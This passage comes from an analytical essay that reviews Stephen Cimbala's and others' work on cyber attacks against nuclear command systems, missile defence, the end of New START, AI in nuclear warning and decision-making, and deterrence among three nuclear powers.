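| It has found an attack and repaired the damage | The balance returns, but mistrust grows |

A government that wrongly believes an intruder has disabled its weapons might give in to a bluff, or it might fire.

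There is little evidence for this mechanism, or for Cimbala's. Gartzke and Lindsay cite CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme that an East German intelligence officer learned about from classified documents. It reportedly included plans to jam Soviet communications just before an attack and to send false orders with computer-simulated voices. They admit that the details are sketchy. The war games described earlier offer some support, since only teams that held a secret cyber weapon used nuclear weapons.

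The contrast between nuclear and cyber weapons is also not absolute. A country advertises that it has missile submarines but hides where they are. An attacker that has never tested its sabotage in a real war should have some doubt that it will work, and the danger is greatest when the attacker is overconfident.

Gartzke and Lindsay expect deterrence to hold best between strong powers that can defend their networks, such as the United States and Russia. Like Lindsay in 2019, they worry more about the United States and North Korea, because the stronger country has good reason to break into the weaker one's command system in case deterrence fails. Their worry qualifies Cimbala's concession about weak opponents, which covered both countries with few nuclear weapons and countries with none. Early cyber attacks may help against a country with no nuclear weapons, but against one with a dozen they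 may remove the shared understanding that keeps it from taking dangerous risks.

The U.S. Army's *The Role of Cyber Conflict in Nuclear Deterrence* argues the opposite, that cyber dominance is necessary to keep the peace between two nuclear rivals. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that a general reputation for cyber skill may discourage challengers. But they argue that dominance over a rival's command system can't deter the rival if the rival doesn't know about it, and may not last once the rival learns of it.

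### Smaller arsenals and the arithmetic of retaliation

Cimbala warned in 2014, 2016 and again in 2022 that small arsenals leave less to spare when a cyber attack accompanies a physical one. In his 2016 article he also pointed out that hacking tools were primitive during the Cold War and that armed forces then depended less on their networks. He quoted Bruce Blair's claim that investigations had found "glaring weaknesses" in the firewalls around American nuclear networks, but reported that a reviewer of Cimbala's article called Blair's assessment "patently false".

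A hypothetical example, not Cimbala's, shows the reasoning. If a country has 1,550 warheads and 40 percent survive a first strike, it has 620 left. If 90 percent of those still receive their orders, it can retaliate with 558. If a cyber attack cuts that share to 50 percent, it can retaliate with only 310, even though the cyber attack destroyed no warheads. The same first strike and cyber attack would leave 2,000 usable warheads to a country that started with 10,000, and 100 to one that started with 500.

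This arithmetic leaves out missile failures, enemy defences and late orders, and it assumes that each warhead's order is lost independently of the others. If a cyber attack had an even chance of blocking every order at once, the average would still be 310, but the actual result would be either 620 or zero, and a reckless attacker might gamble on getting zero. The calculation also leaves out what leaders believe about their own network, which may matter more than its actual condition.

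In *Chasing Its Tail*, Cimbala ran a more detailed comparison with a model that James Tritten originally developed. He gave the United States and Russia hypothetical forces of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, limited to either 1,000 or 500 warheads per country. He varied whether the forces were on alert, and whether they launched on warning of an attack or waited until after it. The table shows how many warheads each country could use to retaliate, with Russia's number first.

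| Condition of the forces | 1,000 limit, physical attack | 1,000 limit, cyber attack added | 500 limit, physical attack | 500 limit, cyber attack added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On alert, launch on warning | 439 / 442 | 196 / 210 | 229 / 239 | 112 / 124 |
| On alert, launch after attack | 366 / 368 | 163 / 175 | 191 / 199 | 93 / 103 |
| Normal readiness, launch on warning | 292 / 295 | 131 / 140 | 153 / 159 | 75 / 82 |
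| Normal readiness, launch after attack | 219 / 221 | 98 / 105 | 115 / 119 | 56 / 62 |

Cimbala says he assumed that the cyber attack would neutralize as many weapons as the physical attack. In his results, the cyber attack neutralizes about half of the weapons that survive the physical attack. He had no evidence for that proportion and presented the exercise as hypothetical.

Even so, the results weaken his warning about small arsenals. The lowest number in the table, 56 warheads, is more than five times Bundy's ten. Cimbala concluded that both countries could still do "historically unprecedented and socially unacceptable damage", and that prospect would deter a sensible attacker in every case. If smaller arsenals are more dangerous, it is probably because, as he put it in 2022, their owners would be more afraid of losing them.

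The model's results also give little support to launch on warning. Doing so increases retaliation by between a fifth and a third, but risks starting a war over a false alarm. Putting forces on alert increases retaliation by at least half.

These numbers depend heavily on the forces Cimbala assumed. With a limit of 1,000 warheads, and forces on alert that wait out the attack, Russia has 366 warheads left in the 2012 article and 285 in the 2014 one. The United States has 368 in both.

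### Missile defence and the end of New START

The 2014 article leaves out cyber attacks and adds missile defences. Cimbala calculated that, at New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, if each country's forces were on alert and waited out an attack, the United States would have 584 warheads left to retaliate with and Russia would have 439. Defences that stopped 20 percent of Russia's warheads would reduce its retaliation to 351, and stopping 80 percent would reduce it to 88. He considered 80 percent optimistic by the standards of the time.

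Cimbala never combined the two dangers in these calculations. Applying the 80 percent defence to the lowest figure in the table above would leave Russia with about 11 warheads. This is an extreme case built on generous assumptions, but it helps explain why Russian planners, who have to plan for what the defences could become, might object to them even though they don't yet work very well. Cimbala warned in 2012 that very capable defences could push the other side towards launch on warning or building more missiles.

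Russia objected to the planned American missile defences in Europe. Even after the Obama administration dropped their last phase in 2013, Moscow still wanted a legally binding promise that the system would not threaten its nuclear forces. Cimbala thought missile defences far more useful against a small attack by a regional power than against a large Russian one, and he saw room for NATO and Russia to cooperate. In 2022 he was still discussing a joint system, though he acknowledged that it would require the two militaries to connect command networks and share secret intelligence. Limits on cyber weapons looked even harder to negotiate, because each government would have to show that it controlled the hackers on its own territory.

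By 2018 Cimbala was more worried about arms control as a whole. He saw little interest in it in the Trump administration's review, and could not tell whether Trump would extend New START, which was due to expire in 2021. He also thought the United States and Russia might permanently abandon the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. He did not reject the review's new weapons outright, and thought that a nuclear cruise missile launched from ships or submarines, for example, might serve as a bargaining chip with Russia.

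The INF Treaty ended in 2019. The United States and Russia extended New START in 2021 for the five years it allowed, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. In September 2025 Putin had offered to keep to the main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but such a promise is voluntary and does not restore inspections. The treaty had also required the two countries to exchange data on their forces. Without that data, each has to rely more on satellites and spies to learn what the other has, and some of that spying takes place inside the other's networks.

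## Artificial intelligence, autonomy and deterrence among several nuclear powers

Cimbala edited a book on artificial intelligence and national security in 1987, but he discusses AI only briefly in his recent articles on deterrence. In *The indelicate balance of terror* (2023), he included AI and nanotechnology among "game changers" whose impact was uncertain. In 2026, he and Adam Lowther listed AI among technologies whose effects on deterrence are hard to forecast. He also wrote an article with Lawrence Korb that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists files under artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons.

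Readers must infer much of what Cimbala's work implies about AI from his arguments about computers in general. Cimbala and Lowther (2024), in *Nuclear Crisis Management for the Information Age*, revisit the four requirements of crisis management and add a warning about "digital decision tools". Technologies that shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it give commanders a better picture of the battlefield, but they may also make it harder to assess the target properly and understand the consequences of an attack. The chapter does not define these tools or mention AI, so the warning could cover anything from a screen that combines radar tracks to a program that recommends a response.

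### Less time to decide

Cimbala and Lowther think decision time is shrinking because weapons reach their targets sooner and a cyber attack could disable the systems that warn of them.

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, people now have less time to check an alert and consult others than at any point since the Cold War.

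AI might also give leaders more time. American warning systems already use partly automated methods to detect and track missiles, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, explains that AI could improve how these systems process, verify and present information. For example, if missiles were twelve minutes from landing and analysts needed five minutes to interpret the data, software that did the work in one minute would give the president four more minutes to think.

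Those minutes are useful only if the president spends them waiting for better evidence. Cimbala and Lowther quote Bruce Blair, who wrote in 1993 that even a well-designed warning system could not save commanders from misjudgement under launch on warning. Acting that fast "cuts short the learning time needed to match perception with reality". Much of this learning comes from new facts, such as a second radar detecting nothing or the expected explosions failing to happen. A faster computer cannot make those facts arrive sooner. So AI would be much more helpful to a government that is willing to wait than to one that plans to fire on the first convincing report.

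### Trust in machine advice

American cyber specialists say an attack can deceive, degrade, deny, disrupt or destroy a network. Cimbala and Lowther consider deception the most dangerous. An intruder in a warning system could make it show false missiles or hide real ones. Leaders who suspected this might be less patient than their Cold War predecessors and might want to strike while they still trusted their data. The United States is replacing its old analog command equipment with digital systems, which makes the problem more pressing.

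The danger in Cimbala and Lowther's chapter is that a leader stops trusting the information on the screen. Much of the recent writing on AI is about the opposite problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence or one's own judgement contradicts it. An officer who has seen a program correctly identify thousands of harmless rocket launches may not question it when it is wrong.

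That record would be little evidence of how well the program recognizes a real attack. Nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to train the software on simulations and missile tests. The builders of expert systems had much the same difficulty in the 1980s. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, notes that some risks come from machine learning itself, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules that people wrote.

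Lin, a specialist in computer security and policy, nevertheless thinks the gloomy view is incomplete. He sees benefits in uses such as operational planning and predictive maintenance, where software estimates which parts will soon fail. If a program wrongly predicts that a submarine's pump will fail, engineers have time to check, and a missed error wastes only a pump. Cimbala's arguments about crises have little bearing on such uses, except that maintenance software needs data from the weapons it monitors, and each new connection gives an intruder another possible way in.

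Cimbala's concern about deception is relevant to the usual safeguard of keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve the action. Science advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) worried that this might be necessary but insufficient, because AI and other technologies can make people's information less reliable. NTI (2025) interviewed 32 experts for its report on the problem. A president who has full authority to refuse a launch but sees only false data is in the same position as state B in Cimbala's example of the altered signal.

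### Threats to hidden forces

AI could also affect deterrence without being used in the command system. Software that sifts sonar and satellite data, for example, might make missile submarines easier to find. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI tracking of submarines could weaken a country's confidence that it could retaliate.

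The danger depends heavily on numbers. Suppose AI gave an attacker an even chance of finding each submarine at sea. Against a country with ten submarines on patrol, the chance of finding them all would be about one in a thousand. Against a country with two it would be one in four, and against a country with one it would be one in two. (This assumes that each search succeeds or fails independently, which would not be true of a breakthrough that exposed every submarine at once.)

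Cimbala and Lowther do not make this argument. In their 2026 article, they expect the United States to stay at the forefront of submarine technology. They worry about Chinese surveillance, and cite an American general who says China has tripled its number of intelligence satellites since 2018. But they see no evidence that China or Russia is building a force able to destroy America's nuclear weapons in a first strike.

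A country's fear of losing its nuclear weapons may affect how it uses AI more than the actual threat to them does. Horowitz (2026), a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confidence a nuclear power has in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. A government that expects to lose its missiles in the first minutes of an attack has a reason to automate its response that a government with submarines safely at sea lacks. This fits Cimbala's 2022 view that countries with small arsenals may be tempted to act early, and helps explain why the same software might be fairly safe in one country and dangerous in another.

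Horowitz acknowledges that there is only "nascent evidence, at best" about how armed forces will use AI in nuclear systems. He adds that automation bias may fade as people gain experience, and that leaders who understand the risks may become more cautious about what they hand over to algorithms.

### Who decides

In his 2016 article on cyberwar, Cimbala wrote, "Human beings remain in charge, not computers and information networks." This is still official policy on launch authority in several countries. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop. According to War on the Rocks, Britain and France joined the United States that year in a statement on keeping human control of nuclear launches. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Ford (2026), in *Artificial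 Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, connects their agreement to the fear that leaders would hand such decisions to a machine.

These promises leave much open. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* points out that the United States, Russia and China have not agreed on what meaningful human control would require in practice. A president who has ninety seconds to accept or reject a computer's recommendation is formally in control, but has much less room for judgment than one who has an hour to question advisers.

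Cimbala and Lowther touch on automation through history, quoting Paul Davis, the RAND analyst who contributed to the 1987 volume. Davis recalled that Kennedy worried in 1961 about American commanders preparing a strike on their own initiative, and tightened his personal control. Soviet leaders feared for their forces and developed the means to launch on warning and to respond automatically. Davis thought such systems could cause an accidental war. The Soviet case is an early example of what Horowitz expects from a country that doubts its second strike.

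Lowther has taken a different position elsewhere. In 2019 he and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States consider its own "dead hand", an AI-based system that could order retaliation by following decisions the president had made beforehand. They thought faster weapons might leave a president too little time to respond. Andersen discusses the idea in *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* and argues against automating nuclear command. The proposal does not appear in the chapter Lowther wrote with Cimbala.

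A government might also want automation to strengthen its threats. A leader's threat to start a nuclear war over a limited attack is hard to believe because carrying it out could be suicidal. The threat becomes more believable if a machine will fire regardless of how the leader feels at the time. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective in this way, though they expect most leaders to refuse the risk.

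By Cimbala's standards, an automated threat would be a terrible way to manage a crisis. It works by removing the leader's way out, and a way out is one of his four requirements. False data in the warning system would also trigger a launch directly, with nobody to hesitate as Moscow did over the stray U-2. The leader would have to convince the enemy that nobody could switch the system off, but if that were true, the leader could not correct a mistake.

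Schwartz and Horowitz are probably right that few leaders would choose this in calm conditions, but fear could change their minds. In the war games that Schneider and colleagues ran, some teams automated their launches after learning that their command systems were vulnerable. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also considers it unlikely that governments will let AI launch weapons, and argues that the danger lies in how AI affects the people who decide. Cimbala's 2016 sentence is still correct about who gives the order, but it does not cover how much a machine has shaped that person's view of the situation.

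Missile defence makes the question harder because there is so little time to act. Discussing a possible joint system between NATO and Russia, Cimbala and Lowther ask who would decide that a warning had become a threat, and whether one country could activate the defences alone or would need everyone's agreement. Governments could hardly settle this while a missile was in flight, so they would have to agree on rules in advance and let officers or software apply them. The same difficulty made AI attractive to the planners of the Strategic Defense Initiative.

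Researchers at King's College London have also studied how AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises. Such simulations can help show what advice a model might give, but they are weaker evidence of how governments would act, because a model playing a national leader does not risk losing a real country and has no advisers who may refuse to go along.

### Why a force sized for one rival may not be enough for two

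Multipolar deterrence is deterrence among three or more nuclear powers, each of which must consider all the others. In *Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, Cimbala (2015) already thought a Cold War framework inadequate for relations between the United States and Russia. The title of his 2023 article alludes to "The Delicate Balance of Terror", in which Albert Wohlstetter argued early in the Cold War that a reliable second strike was hard to maintain. Cimbala thinks China's rise to near equality with the United States and Russia changes that balance again.

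Suppose 600 American warheads would survive an attack, and American planners want 450 of them to strike Russian forces. Those 600 are enough if Russia is the only opponent. If the planners also want 300 for Chinese forces, they are 150 short, and firing 450 at Russia would leave only 150 to deter China.

The shortage depends on what planners target. Under counterforce targeting, which aims at the enemy's weapons, each new Chinese missile silo adds a target. Under countervalue targeting, which aims at cities and industry, new enemy missiles add hardly any targets, and 600 warheads could devastate both countries. Lowther and Cimbala (2026), in *Nuclear Strategic Parity in a Tripolar World*, observe that supporters of the present arsenal tend to favour moving towards countervalue targeting, while supporters of a larger one want to keep counterforce.

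Much of their article responds to the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States, half of whose members were appointed by Republicans and half by Democrats. In 2023 all of them signed a report warning that the country would soon face two nuclear peers and was not prepared to do so. The commission wanted existing modernization programmes completed and raised the possibility of deploying more warheads, but did not say how many.

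Lowther and Cimbala recommend "dynamic parity", a plan from McGiffin and Lowther under which the American arsenal would roughly equal those of Russia, China and North Korea combined, growing or shrinking as theirs did. They are most worried about shorter-range weapons, of which Russia and China have more than the United States. In one of their scenarios, Russia uses very small nuclear weapons in Ukraine, China moves against Taiwan, and both then strike American forces overseas. The president could respond with conventional weapons, with low-yield nuclear weapons based in Europe or carried by submarines in Asia, or by starting a strategic nuclear war. Lowther and Cimbala fear that a conventional response would look weak, and they think the present arsenal would not let the president match Russia and China at each further step of escalation.

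This argument differs from Cimbala's earlier calculations of surviving forces. In 2012 he found that even the smallest retaliation in his model would do unacceptable damage, which implies that beyond some point the number of weapons stops mattering. In 2026 he and Lowther write that the overall size of an arsenal helps determine who backs down in a crisis. Both claims can be true, since an arsenal can be large enough to prevent an attack on the homeland and still be too small to win a confrontation over Taiwan. But the second claim is harder to establish, and it makes it much harder to say how many weapons are enough. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) points out that words such as "credible" and "sufficient" mean little until someone states what the forces are supposed to do.

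Part of their case comes from prospect theory, a psychological theory that people give more weight to losses than to equal gains. They expect a president who faces two strong rivals to see action as a likely loss and hold back. However, under the same theory, people take bigger risks to avoid a loss. A president about to lose an ally might therefore gamble, and so might Xi or Putin if they believed they were recovering something already theirs.

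Another problem with matching two rivals at once is that three countries cannot all do it unless they all have zero warheads. Suppose the United States, Russia and China have 1,000 warheads each, and each wants as many as the other two combined. If the United States builds up to 2,000, Russia needs 3,000, and China then needs 5,000. Cioffi-Revilla, a social scientist at George Mason University, similarly concludes that no levels of armament can support stable deterrence among three or more adversaries unless they form two alliances.

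Dynamic parity therefore makes most sense if Russia and China will act as one side. Lowther and Cimbala think the two are growing closer, but call the extent of their nuclear cooperation uncertain and cite leaked Russian files that describe training for an invasion by China. They accept that their plan might start an arms race, but consider that better than being inferior. To reduce the risk, they suggest choosing each weapon's range and location so that it could reach Russia or China but not both.

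The Arms Control Association's *A Not-So-Strategic Posture Commission* objects that the commission treated three-way deterrence as simply a problem of too few weapons. Cimbala's writing gives this objection some support. The title of his 2025 article on the commission refers to "cognitive complexity", a term psychologists use for how many sides of a problem a person can distinguish and connect. More warheads would give a president more options, but Cimbala wrote in 1984 that a larger set of options is not necessarily better.

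### AI in a three-way rivalry

Cimbala links AI to this rivalry only briefly. He and Lowther write that AI, autonomous weapons and several other technologies make an already complex three-way relationship even harder to forecast. They add that war games can widen the range of possibilities planners consider but cannot predict which will happen. They don't explain how AI would change relations among the three countries. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2026) discusses the growth of several rival arsenals together with the effect of AI and hypersonic weapons on decision time.

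Horowitz's argument suggests that if the United States built enough weapons to match Russia and China together, both countries might become less confident that their own forces would survive, and so more willing to automate. China's expansion could have the opposite effect. With hundreds more missiles, China would have less reason to fear a first strike or to automate any part of its response. This build-up, which Lowther and Cimbala regard as a threat, might therefore make Chinese use of AI safer.

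A third nuclear power also makes it harder to identify an attacker. In the Cold War, American officers who saw a large missile attack could assume it was Soviet. With three powers, they must work out who fired and whether the other rival is involved, and an intruder could try to make one country's attack look like another's. Software might help them sort through the evidence faster, but an error could lead to retaliation against a country that had done nothing.
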